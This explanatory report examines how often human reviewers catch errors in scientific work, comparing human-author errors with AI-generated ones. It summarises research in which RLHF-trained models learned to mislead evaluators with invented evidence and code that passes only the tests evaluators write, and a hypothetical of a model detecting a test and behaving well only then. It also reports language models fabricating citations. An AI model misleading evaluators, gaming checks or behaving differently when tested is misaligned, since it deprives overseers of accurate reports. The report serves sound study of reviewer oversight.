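# Whether Human Reviewers Notice the Errors That AI Systems Make in Scientific Work

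## How well reviewers find ordinary human errors

In peer review, researchers who took no part in a piece of scientific work examine it, usually before a journal or conference publishes it. They read the manuscript, report on its merits and faults, and advise the editor to accept it, reject it or ask for changes. They seldom repeat the work. As *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) explains, peer review is based on the assumption that the author has already checked the work and takes responsibility for it, and that the reviewer is checking it a second time.

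AI systems now produce the things that reviewers check, including papers, proofs, data analyses and code. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of AI agents a topic and told them to make progress on it. Within weeks, the agents had produced more drafts and proofs than the researchers could review in months. The researchers found no major scientific errors in the part they had checked. But AI-written work can contain errors that reviewers rarely met before, such as references to nonexistent papers, derivations that are stated confidently but fail, data that nobody collected, and code that doesn't do what the paper describes. Experiments can measure how often human reviewers notice such errors, but the results mean little unless we also know how often reviewers notice the errors that human authors make.

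A reviewer may miss an error because she reads the faulty passage without recognising the fault, because she never examines the passage, or because somebody picked the work she sees for looking right. More expertise helps only with the first of these.

### Counting what a reviewer finds

*Detection sensitivity* is the probability that a reviewer reports an error that is present in the work they examine. A *false alarm* is a report of an error that does not exist. *Prevalence* is the share of works that contain a given kind of error. The counts below are invented and describe one reviewer who checks 200 papers for one kind of error.

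| | Reviewer reports the error | Reviewer does not report it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper contains the error | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Paper does not contain it | 8 | 152 | 160 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Here, 40 of the 200 papers contain the error, a prevalence of 20 per cent. The reviewer reports it in 12 of those 40, a detection sensitivity of 30 per cent, and raises 8 false alarms among the other 160. An editor learns little from her silence, because 28 of the 180 papers in which she reports nothing contain the error. That is 16 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for papers that nobody has read.

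Her reports are more informative, since 12 of the 20 are right. This share, called the *precision* of her reports, depends on how many of the papers contain the error as well as on her skill. If the same reviewer reads 2,000 papers, of which 40 contain the error, she still makes 12 correct reports. But her 5 per cent rate of false alarms now applies to 1,960 papers and produces 98 false reports, so only about one report in nine is right.

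Telling whether an AI system wrote a text, or *authorship detection*, is a different task from finding errors in it. A reviewer who spots a chatbot's stock phrases in an introduction still doesn't know whether the regression in the results section is correct, since people also run regressions incorrectly and plenty of AI-written text contains no errors. We therefore can't reliably predict a reviewer's score on one task from her score on the other.

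### Errors planted on purpose

Nobody knows how many errors an ordinary manuscript contains, so researchers can't measure what share of them reviewers find. Experimenters therefore plant a known number of errors in manuscripts.

One way to test reviewers is to send them an invented paper. Baxt and colleagues did this in a 1998 study for the journal *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, using a fictitious manuscript full of errors they had sorted beforehand into major and minor. According to the study's abstract, the manuscript went to 262 reviewers. KevinMD (2013), a physicians' blog, gives the number as 203, which is probably how many replied. Inventing the paper gives the experimenter control over every flaw, but the result may read less like the papers reviewers normally see. Other researchers have preferred to add errors to a real paper.

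Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn introduced eight areas of weakness into a paper that a weekly medical journal had already accepted, then sent it to 420 people in the journal's database of reviewers. They reported the results in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997), a year before the full account appeared in *JAMA*. Of the 420 people, 221 sent back reports. The median reviewer commented on two of the eight weaknesses, and no reviewer commented on more than five. The trial tested whether reviewers do better when they do not know who the authors are, or when they have to sign their reports, and neither condition made a significant difference. One of the five groups did not know that it was taking part in a study, and its results did not differ significantly from the others'. This is some evidence that reviewers do not behave differently under observation, though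 with about 44 reports per group the trial could have missed a modest effect.

In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) describe a later, larger trial at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. They took three published reports of randomised trials, removed the authors' names, changed the titles, and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. All three papers were about ways of organising clinical work, so that the topic would suit reviewers from any branch of medicine. Of the 1,256 reviewers they assessed, 609 were eligible and agreed to take part. All received the first paper. One group then attended a full day of training, another received a self-taught package, and a control group received no training. The second paper went out two to three months after the first, and the third about six months after that. Two researchers who did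 not know which group each reviewer belonged to counted the errors each review identified, and their counts agreed closely.

| Manuscript | Reviewers | Errors planted | Found per reviewer | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee, Gale and Martyn | all groups | 8 | 2 (median) | 25% |
| *BMJ* paper 1 | all, before training | 9 major | 2.58 (mean) | 29% |
| *BMJ* paper 2 | no training | 9 major | 2.13 | 24% |
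| | self-taught package | 9 major | 3.14 | 35% |
| | one-day workshop | 9 major | 2.96 | 33% |
| *BMJ* paper 3 | no training | 9 major | 2.71 | 30% |
| | self-taught package | 9 major | 3.37 | 37% |
| | one-day workshop | 9 major | 3.18 | 35% |

Training helped reviewers find about one more error out of nine, and on the third paper the difference between the groups was no longer significant after adjustment. Training had a clearer effect on verdicts. On the second paper, 92 per cent of the self-taught group recommended rejection, compared with 76 per cent of the controls. Cochrane, which compiles systematic reviews of medical evidence, later pooled ten studies of reviewer training and also concluded that training "may slightly improve" the ability to detect errors.

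The number of errors caught varied widely between reviewers. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on predatory publishers and peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the first *BMJ* paper. If every reviewer had the same 29 per cent chance of catching each error, independently of the other errors, the standard deviation would be √(9 × 0.29 × 0.71), or about 1.4, so reviewers differed by more than chance would produce. The evidence for predicting which reviewers will be good is thin and partly contradictory. KevinMD also recounts a study of 2,856 reviews for *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, in which none of experience, academic rank, or formal training in epidemiology or statistics significantly predicted better reviews. Susan van Rooyen and colleagues, in another of the Peer Review Congress abstracts, found slightly higher scores among reviewers with such training. Both studies found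 that younger reviewers wrote better reviews, but both rated the overall quality of a review, which is a looser measure than the number of errors the reviewer caught.

Journals usually ask more than one reviewer, but even together reviewers miss many errors. If each reviewer independently found 29 per cent of the errors, two would together find about half (1 − 0.71²) and three would find 64 per cent. These figures are upper limits, because some errors are hard for everybody to find and a second reviewer adds little on those.

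Several things could make the trials misleading. The *BMJ* reviewers were unpaid and knew the papers were part of a study, so they may have made more or less effort than usual. Some looked up the papers, found the published originals, and either assumed the work must be good or realised that someone had corrupted it and searched harder. Reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who continued. This difference would make the published averages too high for reviewers in general.

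The strongest objection is that reviewers who have found two or three fatal flaws can already reject the paper and have no reason to keep looking, so their reports understate what they could have found. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) re-examined the same reviews and reported that reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. These reviewers had not found enough to reject the paper, so stopping early cannot explain what they missed. Among reviewers who went on to a second paper, 30 per cent had not recommended rejecting the first, which had nine major errors in it.

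The researchers recorded how many planted errors each reviewer mentioned. Their outcomes did not include false alarms, or complaints about sound passages, so a reviewer who objected to everything would have scored well.

### Which errors reviewers find

In all three *BMJ* papers, reviewers reported biased randomisation more often than any other error. A randomised trial assigns patients to treatments by chance so that the groups start out alike, and a faulty assignment removes the main reason for believing the result. The fault is well known and appears in a predictable place, near the start of the methods. Even so, only a little over 60 per cent of the reviewers who recommended rejection identified it, and fewer than 40 per cent of the others did. Schroter and colleagues say that reviewers are especially likely to miss errors in the context of the study. They do not explain further, but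 a plausible reason is that judging a study's context requires knowledge from outside the manuscript, while a randomisation procedure can be judged from the text alone.

Detection rates for real errors are at least as low. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. According to an editorial summarised in the NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review*, 260 readers missed 95 per cent of the 39 discrepancies in one clinical trial report. A discrepancy is a contradiction between two statements in the same report. Recognising one often takes little expertise once the statements are side by side, so those readers most likely never compared them.

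An experiment by Emerson and colleagues separates attention from knowledge more cleanly. They wrote two versions of one trial report, identical except that the main finding was positive in one and showed no difference in the other, and had 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals assess them. EASE's summary, *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), reports that reviewers detected more errors in the no-difference version and rated the methods of the positive version more highly. The errors were equally recognisable in both versions, so the difference lay in how inclined reviewers were to look for them.

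Reviewers probably also find fewer errors because they have to judge novelty, importance and clarity in the same reading. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people who assessed several criteria at once assessed each less well. It describes the same pattern in GPT-4, which did poorly when told to review a paper and better when told to find errors.

### Errors left in published machine-learning papers

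The medical trials are old, and they concern methods sections. The nearest thing to a survey of human error in mathematics and computing is *To Err Is Human*, by Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), who built an automated checker on GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI. The first pass looks for objective mistakes, such as wrong calculations, invalid derivations and contradictions between text and table. The second re-examines each candidate, discards those it classifies as false positives, and marks as "substantive" any that could change a result, alter its interpretation or confuse a typical reader. The checker does not assess novelty, experimental design or style.

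Bianchi and colleagues ran the checker on 2,500 papers that had passed peer review at two leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, or the journal TMLR. The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2 per cent of papers. Mathematics and formulas accounted for 54.0 per cent of the flags, running text for 31.4 per cent, tables and figures for 9.3 per cent, and cross-references for the rest. Between 24 and 36 per cent of papers, depending on the venue, had at least one flag marked substantive.

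To measure how many flags were real mistakes, the researchers, who had also built the tool, drew 60 papers at random from those with at least one substantive flag and divided them among themselves. They confirmed 263 of the 316 flags in these papers, a precision of 83.2 per cent. Many of the false alarms came from converting PDF pages to text. In one, the software dropped a square root sign, and the checker flagged a convergence rate that was correct in the original. The 83.2 per cent may slightly overstate the checker's precision, because papers with a substantive flag probably contain more real mistakes than the average paper, and precision rises with the prevalence of mistakes.

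To measure detection sensitivity, which they call recall, Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers by members of the team. The checker found 60.0 per cent of them, ranging from 66.7 per cent in mathematics and formulas to 53.8 per cent in cross-references. If both figures held across the whole collection, the 4.66 flags per paper would correspond to about 3.9 real mistakes, and the true total, including those the checker missed, would be nearer 6.5. This estimate is rough because it rests on 60 hand-checked papers and 90 artificial mistakes.

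Most of the mistakes are small, like a table that gives 1,000 optimisation steps where the text gives 500, but some are larger. A 2021 ICLR paper has a theorem that a certain network never gives two different graphs the same representation, provided its component functions never give different inputs the same output. The proof assumes that if the pooled outputs of two graphs match, their nodes must match too. Two graphs of two unconnected nodes each are enough for a counterexample. The nodes of the first start with the values 0 and 2, and one layer of the network turns these into 1 and 3; those of the second start with 1 and 3 and become 0 and 2. The final step pools the values from before and after the layer, so both graphs end up as the set 0, 1, 2, 3. In a 2020 ICLR paper, one invalid step in a probability argument undermines three of the four main theoretical results. A 2023 NeurIPS paper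 states that the product of two positive semidefinite matrices is always positive semidefinite. This is false, and many reviewers in the field would know that if they stopped to consider it.

These errors got past the authors, the reviewers and the editors, so their number does not measure how well reviewers find errors. A paper is left with four mistakes whether reviewers caught one of five or 36 of 40. Some of the 2,500 papers may not be purely human work, because the collection runs to 2025 and authors had chatbots by then. But the checker already flagged 4.1 mistakes per paper at ICLR in 2018, before a language model could have drafted a paper. The count later rose to 5.2 at ICLR in 2025, and from 3.8 to 5.9 at NeurIPS between 2021 and 2025. The rise could have several causes, but longer papers do not fully explain it, because the increase at NeurIPS remains when the checker reads only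 the first ten pages.

Sensitivity also varies with the type of error, even for the same checker, so a single figure for how good a reviewer is, human or machine, is incomplete without the types of error tested. For the FLAWS benchmark, Xi and colleagues used language models to insert 713 errors into accepted conference papers, each designed to invalidate one of the paper's claims, and discarded the trivial ones. GPT-5, allowed ten guesses per paper, located 39.1 per cent of them. Bianchi and colleagues measured 60.0 per cent with the same model on a mixture that included typos and wrong citations. The two studies used different procedures, so the gap is only suggestive, and both figures describe a 2025 model.

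### The comparison that a missed AI error needs

Reviewers in the planted-error trials missed between about two thirds and three quarters of faults that were entirely familiar to their profession. A reviewer's failure to notice an AI system's mistake is therefore not, by itself, evidence that AI errors are harder to notice. If 70 of 100 reviewers overlook such a mistake, they have done as well as the *BMJ* reviewers did with their first paper. The error's unfamiliarity becomes a possible explanation only when reviewers miss the AI error more often than they miss a comparable human one.

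How bad a miss rate looks depends on which human errors count as "comparable". A rate of 95 per cent looks very poor beside the *BMJ* trial but unremarkable beside the 260 readers and their 39 discrepancies. A fair test would give reviewers the same time and materials to find failed derivations by AI systems and by human authors, equally serious and equally deep in the manuscript. It would also count false alarms, since reviewers told to expect AI errors may simply object more often. Schroter and colleagues warn against extending their results beyond reports of randomised trials, so the medical trials cannot provide the human comparison when the work is a proof or a program.

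## Why errors made by AI might be harder to notice: the UK AI Security Institute's argument

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, argue that reviewers will find AI errors harder to spot than comparable human ones. They examine a plan to have AI agents do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. The agents' papers would support an estimate of whether the next generation of AI is safe to deploy. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents are not trying to sabotage anything, but argue that the papers could still contain serious errors that human reviewers miss. Part of their argument is about how errors combine across many papers, but much of it applies to a reviewer checking a single piece of work.

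Bowkis and colleagues sort research tasks by how easily somebody can judge the result. A *crisp* task, such as proving a theorem or coding an experiment, has clear success criteria that experts agree on, while a *fuzzy* task lacks them. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. They worry about fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding what an experiment on a weak model implies about a stronger one.

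The division is less sharp in practice. An agent trying to provoke bad behaviour from a model has to choose what to look for and how to interpret what happens, even if the task looks crisp from outside. Reviewers also don't always check crisp claims. The 2023 NeurIPS paper passed peer review even though it contained a false and entirely crisp statement about matrices.

### Where the errors would come from

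Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make *alien mistakes*, which are unlike human ones because the agents work differently from people. In their example, an agent writes a test of whether a model is scheming, meaning covertly pursuing its own objective, and names the file scheming_test.py. A model that can see the file name can infer that it is being tested and behave well until the test is over. The result is then reassuring but is not evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. Renaming the file would fix this, but a reviewer with only the manuscript never sees the name, and one with the code may take it for a helpful label.

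The example is hypothetical, and the error isn't obviously alien, since programmers learn to give files descriptive names and a person new to this kind of experiment might do the same. Bowkis and colleagues also describe a subtler version: language models can detect who wrote a text from small clues, so a model might recognise a test through features that no human reviewer would think to check.

Training could also make errors harder to notice. Developers commonly use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. This discourages mistakes that raters recognise, but a wrong answer that looks right to them gets as high a rating as a right one. The errors that remain are therefore mostly ones that people miss.

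Suppose that a model's papers contain 100 errors, 50 of a kind that reviewers catch 80 per cent of the time and 50 of a kind that they catch 20 per cent of the time. Reviewers catch 50 of the 100, a detection sensitivity of 50 per cent. If training removes exactly the errors that reviewers would have caught, 10 of the easy kind and 40 of the hard kind remain. New reviewers who catch each kind at the old rates will find 16 of these 50, a sensitivity of 32 per cent. The work has still improved, because reviewers now miss 34 errors instead of 50. It would be much worse if training replaced the easy errors with hard ones, so that the total stayed at 100 while reviewers caught fewer and fewer. Sensitivity could be low in either case, so telling them apart also requires the number of errors.

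Human scientists also write to satisfy reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues claim only that training optimises AI research for approval to a greater extent.

They also expect that methods for aligning AI systems far more capable than people may rely on concepts that people cannot follow. In that case, reviewers could not find the flaw however much time they had. This is a prediction, and they give no present example. The volume of AI-written work is already a problem. Gusev and Bernal Neira found that their agents wrote faster than they could read. More papers contain more errors, and hurried reviewers are likely to catch a smaller share of them. If agents also invent the metrics that later research tries to improve, a flaw that reviewers miss in one metric will carry over into all the work that relies on it.

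### How reviewers decide where to look

Most reviewers look hardest at the passages that seem most likely to be wrong, and they judge this partly from cues elsewhere in the manuscript, such as fluent prose, correct notation, and care in the easy parts. These cues are useful because people tend to acquire the relevant skills together. Somebody who writes in a field's standard notation, for example, has usually spent years solving its problems.

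*AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025), an essay in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, explains why such cues might fail for AI. Human mistakes cluster at the edges of what a person knows, and become more common when the person is tired or distracted. People who make mistakes in calculus are also likely to answer "I don't know" to some calculus questions. According to Schneier and Sanders, language models' errors do not cluster around particular topics. A model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to produce the claim that cabbages eat goats. They add that these errors are worded as confidently as true statements.

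This difference matters to a reviewer who checks a few steps and trusts the rest. Suppose half of all human authors are careful and get 5 per cent of the steps in a derivation wrong, while the other half are careless and get 30 per cent wrong, for an average of 17.5 per cent. If a reviewer checks five steps and finds them all correct, the author is probably one of the careful ones, and the chance that the next step is wrong falls to about 9 per cent. Now suppose an AI system also gets 17.5 per cent of steps wrong, but its errors are scattered at random. After five correct steps, the chance of an error in the sixth is still 17.5 per cent. A reviewer who judges the AI system's derivation as if a human had written it will therefore underestimate that chance by about half.

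The reviewer will also learn less from the errors she does find. When a human author gets one step wrong, the chance that the next step is wrong rises to about 26 per cent, which is a good reason to check the rest of the derivation. An error by this AI system does not change the chance that its next step is wrong.

Real AI systems probably fall somewhere between these two cases. Schneier and Sanders give no measurements, and they were describing the models of early 2025. They also mention that language models make some of the same errors as people, such as losing track of facts in the middle of long documents. Bowkis and colleagues themselves report that false proofs, overselling and cheating on tests appear to get worse on harder tasks, so a reviewer still has reason to check the hardest passages most closely. But she can't safely infer from a well-written introduction that the derivation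 is sound.

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) provides some direct evidence about fluency. It compared manuscripts written with and without the help of language models. More complex writing went with greater scientific merit in the human-written manuscripts, but with lower peer assessments of merit in the LLM-assisted ones. Promotional language followed the same pattern. The paper concludes that complex language often disguises weak work. But if peers rated these manuscripts lower, the language cannot have misled them very much. The result is better evidence that complex prose is no longer a useful sign of merit than that it leads reviewers to miss errors. The paper also suggests that editors may now rely more on authors' reputations and institutions, which would be poor guides to a derivation that the named author did not write.

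### Three explanations of a missed error

A reviewer may miss an error because she does not recognise it, because she does not look where it is, or because an earlier process has removed the errors she would have caught. Each explanation predicts a different observation and calls for a different remedy.

| Explanation | What would support it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Not recognised | She still sees nothing wrong when somebody points to the passage | Expertise and training |
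| Not looked for | She finds the error once somebody points to it | More time, a checklist, access to the artifacts |
| Selected to pass | With the same time, she catches a larger share of the errors in the system's unselected work | Reviewing work drawn at random before the selection |

An experimenter who points reviewers to particular passages has to include sound ones, because pointing to a passage hints that something is wrong with it. If reviewers object to the sound passages as often as to the faulty ones, they haven't recognised the errors. For such tests, Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that are easy for an expert to judge and hard for anybody else. Experts can locate the errors, and the experimenter can then see whether other reviewers recognise them.

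Selection affects the work itself, so it can occur together with either of the reviewer's own failures. It can also happen without training. A researcher who asks a system for twenty drafts and submits the one that looks best has selected for work that looks right. A reviewer who is as skilled and diligent as ever may then catch a smaller share of the errors.

The reasons that Bowkis and colleagues give would make reviewers miss errors in different ways. Haste mostly stops reviewers from looking, and arguments beyond human understanding stop them from recognising a flaw. An alien mistake could have either effect. A reviewer might never open the folder containing scheming_test.py, or might read the file's name and not recognise the problem.

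### An experiment on selection

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared how well people judged a model's outputs before and after the model was trained for human approval. In one task, the model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write their own tests and run the program. The evaluators did not know which version of the model had produced an output, and they were paid more for correct verdicts.

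For the questions, the training used scores from one of two reward models, one built from human judgements on this task and the other from general user preferences. For the programs, it rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Training barely improved the models' correctness, but it raised the share of outputs that evaluators approved by between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points.

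Wen and colleagues report how often evaluators approved wrong outputs. The table instead shows the share of wrong outputs that evaluators did not approve, on questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Questions, general reward | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs | 70.4% | 52.1% |

These figures are a generous measure of detection sensitivity because evaluators judged the whole output without having to find the error, and because the count includes unsure evaluators among those who did not approve.

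The evaluators tried at least as hard with the trained models. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training. On the programs they spent slightly longer after training, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. But their checks had become less informative. They often began by looking for code that fails on extreme inputs, and the trained model wrote less of it. Before training, incorrect programs typically failed the evaluator's first test, but after training they could pass every test the evaluator wrote. The trained model's programs were also more tangled and had fewer helper functions, which led evaluators to read the code less and test it more.

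The arguments about the passages changed in a similar way. Before training, the model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which evaluators noticed easily. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, the evaluator cited the model's fabricated statistics as a reason for agreeing with its wrong answer. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, the models' remaining errors misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the choice of reward, rather than training itself, caused the effect.

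Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since raised a serious criticism of the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They inspected the code and found that the question-answering model saw only a short piece of each passage during training. In about 86 to 88 per cent of cases, the piece did not contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward models did not see the passage at all. Training could therefore only teach the model to sound right. When they used a newer model and supplied the full text, its accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent with training, and the misleading behaviour disappeared from their simulation. With the newer model, it did not appear even when they shortened the passages again.

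They tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human part of the study. The problems they found for the programs were milder, and included a limit on output length that may have encouraged dense code. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that the experiment shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

The criticism does not invalidate the human measurements. Wen and colleagues' evaluators judged outputs from models that had learned to win approval without becoming more accurate, and they caught far fewer of the wrong ones. This is good evidence that selection can lower reviewers' sensitivity even when their effort stays the same, but weak evidence that developers' usual methods produce such models. None of the evaluators was reviewing scientific work.

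### Reasons to doubt the argument

Bowkis and colleagues concede that many of the errors in today's AI research are "currently relatively easy to catch", but expect this to change as agents take on work that is harder to verify. They may overestimate how easy today's errors are to catch, because the known errors are only the ones that somebody caught. The paper also relies on argument, without an experiment or any comparison of how often reviewers find AI errors and human ones.

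Alien mistakes might be easier to notice because they are odd. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two related studies in which people thought a system less accurate after it failed at something easy than after it failed at something hard. These studies concern how people react to an error once they know about it, so they don't establish that people notice odd errors more often. But a reviewer who finds an odd error may trust the rest of the paper less and search it more thoroughly.

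The argument also contains a tension. If raters notice odd errors, training for approval should remove them, and the errors that survive should look ordinary. Alien mistakes would then persist mainly where raters do not look, such as in a file name. Schneier and Sanders propose using human feedback to make AI mistakes more human-like, by penalising less intelligible mistakes more heavily. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, this proposal could backfire, because errors that look more natural to raters may be easier to miss.

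Reviewers might learn to recognise new kinds of error. The closest evidence comes from authorship detection. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises studies in which people distinguished AI-written text from human writing little better than chance, and a short training course raised their accuracy only to about 55 per cent. But people who used language models for writing every day identified AI-generated non-fiction accurately and could point to the phrases that revealed it. They seem to have learned this through long experience. If the same holds for errors, reviewers who work with these systems daily should improve, though a new model may make different errors and make some of that experience outdated.

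Joe Carlsmith took a more hopeful view of human review before the paper appeared. His *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) argues that much empirical alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. The planted-error trials suggest that individual reviewers only partly explain that record, since they missed most of the errors. Bowkis and colleagues attribute it to repeated testing. Physicists widely accepted the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon it. Later work can correct an AI system's errors in the same way, provided that nobody does something irreversible first. Bowkis and colleagues fear that in alignment somebody might do so by deploying a dangerous system on the basis of a mistaken safety assessment.

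Readers who know that AI-written papers contain mistakes they cannot locate can also protect themselves by giving each paper less weight. They would be misled less often, but they would also learn less from the papers that are right.

Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment in which one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team, with AI assistance, tries to find them. The experiment would show which errors evade which methods of review. But errors that an agent hides on instruction may differ from those it makes unprompted. Wen and colleagues tested an automated detector that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. The detector did no better than chance on their own model, which had not been deliberately trained to do this.

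## Fabricated citations in papers that passed peer review

A *fabricated citation* is a reference to a work that does not exist. A wrong year or misspelt name in a reference to a real work is a different kind of error, and one that authors have always made. Fabricated citations should be among the easiest AI errors to catch, because a reviewer can search for the title without needing the data, the code or much knowledge of the subject.

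Language models fabricate citations because they do not look references up unless they have a search tool. As Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *GhostCite*, a model combines author names, plausible titles and well-known venues into something that looks like a reference. Across the 13 models they tested, the share of invalid citations ranged from 14 to 95 per cent.

### The NeurIPS 2025 papers

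In January 2026 the company GPTZero reported that it had scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists 100 faulty citations that got past the three or more reviewers of each paper.

Accounts differ on whether these 100 citations came from 51 or 53 papers because GPTZero's page gives both numbers, 51 in its introduction and 53 in its table heading. Most later accounts repeat 53. The table lists the citations under 51 different titles, so 51 is probably right for the current list. Either figure is about 1 per cent of the papers scanned.

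GPTZero sells the software that found the citations, and its chief executive said ICLR had hired the company to check future submissions (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). The company therefore benefits from a large count. But its staff checked each flagged citation by hand, and it published all 100, so anyone can look them up. Its claim that the software catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations is harder to assess, because the page describes no test of it.

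GPTZero's count also includes some references to real works. One of these cites MuSR, a paper on testing how models reason, but leaves out two of its authors, adds a person who did not write it and names the wrong conference. The number of cited works that do not exist is therefore somewhat below 100.

### What the citations are made of

Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 citations by their most prominent fault.

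| Type | What is wrong | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | Authors, title and publication details are all invented | 66 |
| Partial attribute corruption | Real details stand beside false ones | 27 |
| Identifier hijacking | A working identifier leads to a different paper | 4 |
| Placeholder hallucination | Template text remains, such as "Firstname Lastname" | 2 |
| Semantic hallucination | The title suits the field but belongs to no work | 1 |

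One of the 27 partly corrupted citations credits Mario Paolone and eight other researchers with "A benchmark model for power system stability controls". It places the article in *IEEE Transactions on Power Systems*, volume 35, issue 5, pages 3627 to 3635, in 2020. The nine researchers are real and did publish a paper together in 2020, but the title, journal, volume, issue and page numbers are all wrong. The reference is internally consistent, and a power engineer might recognise the names and feel reassured, but a search for the title would expose the error.

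Another citation consists entirely of real details, but they come from two different papers. It attributes "DeepFM", which presents a method for predicting which links people will click, to Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba, and gives the venue as ICLR 2015. Other people wrote "DeepFM". Kingma and Ba did publish at ICLR in 2015, but their paper introduced Adam, one of the most widely used training methods in machine learning.

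Ansari classified the citations by himself, relying on GPTZero's notes. His procedure assigned a second type of fault to every citation, so it was almost inevitable that every citation would combine at least two. In 63 cases the second type was semantic hallucination, which means little more than that the title sounded plausible. Ansari presents the combination of faults as a critical finding and argues that it explains why reviewers missed the fabrications.

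### How many there are, and how auditors decide

An auditor with millions of references cannot search for each one by hand, and failing to find a work does not prove that it doesn't exist. The larger audits used different methods to deal with these problems, and the rates of fabricated citations they reported differ widely.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues looked for fabricated references in 2,471,758 biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026 and reported the results in a letter to *The Lancet*. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*, they kept only references with a PubMed identifier, a number that points to a record in the main index of biomedical literature. This left 97.1 million of 125.6 million references. Their software compared each reference with the record at its identifier. It classed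 a reference as fabricated if the reference did not match the record and its title appeared in none of the major databases.

An analysis of PubMed-indexed papers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Practical Neurology notes that the researchers estimated how many of the references they flagged were fabricated, but not how many fabrications they missed.

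Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, instead searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in the preprint collections arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They looked for each title in two large databases, removed references to non-academic sources, corrected titles that their software had extracted badly, and tried Google Scholar for the rest. Because some real works still had no match, they measured the share of unmatched titles before language models came into wide use and counted only the later excess as fabricated. They can therefore estimate how many references are fabricated, but not identify which ones.

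They estimate 146,932 for 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued to the end of the year. In August the excess was 0.39 per cent of references on arXiv, 0.21 per cent on bioRxiv, 1.91 per cent on SSRN and 0.27 per cent in PubMed Central.

Both audits cover PubMed Central, but their results there differ widely. Topaz's team classed about one reference in 24,000 as fabricated over the whole period, while Zhao and colleagues estimate about one in 370 for August 2025. The rise over time explains only a small part of the gap. An invented work has no PubMed identifier, so Topaz's team could count it only if the reference carried another work's identifier, and their total is almost certainly too low. Zhao and colleagues call their estimate conservative, but it would also rise if authors began to cite more real works that the databases lack. On the other hand, they may miss a fabrication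 that other authors have copied, because they accept a title as real if several papers cite it.

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, checked all 17,842 papers from six conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. They concentrated on references that mentioned arXiv or the field's own conferences, because good catalogues exist for both. Their software flagged a reference if no catalogued title was at least 90 per cent similar, and they then searched for the work by hand. They classed it as non-existent if they found nothing, or if the nearest match differed in at least two important details, such as title and authors. By this standard, 295 papers (20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025) contained at least one fabricated citation. The share was 3.7 per cent at EMNLP 2025, the latest of the six conferences.

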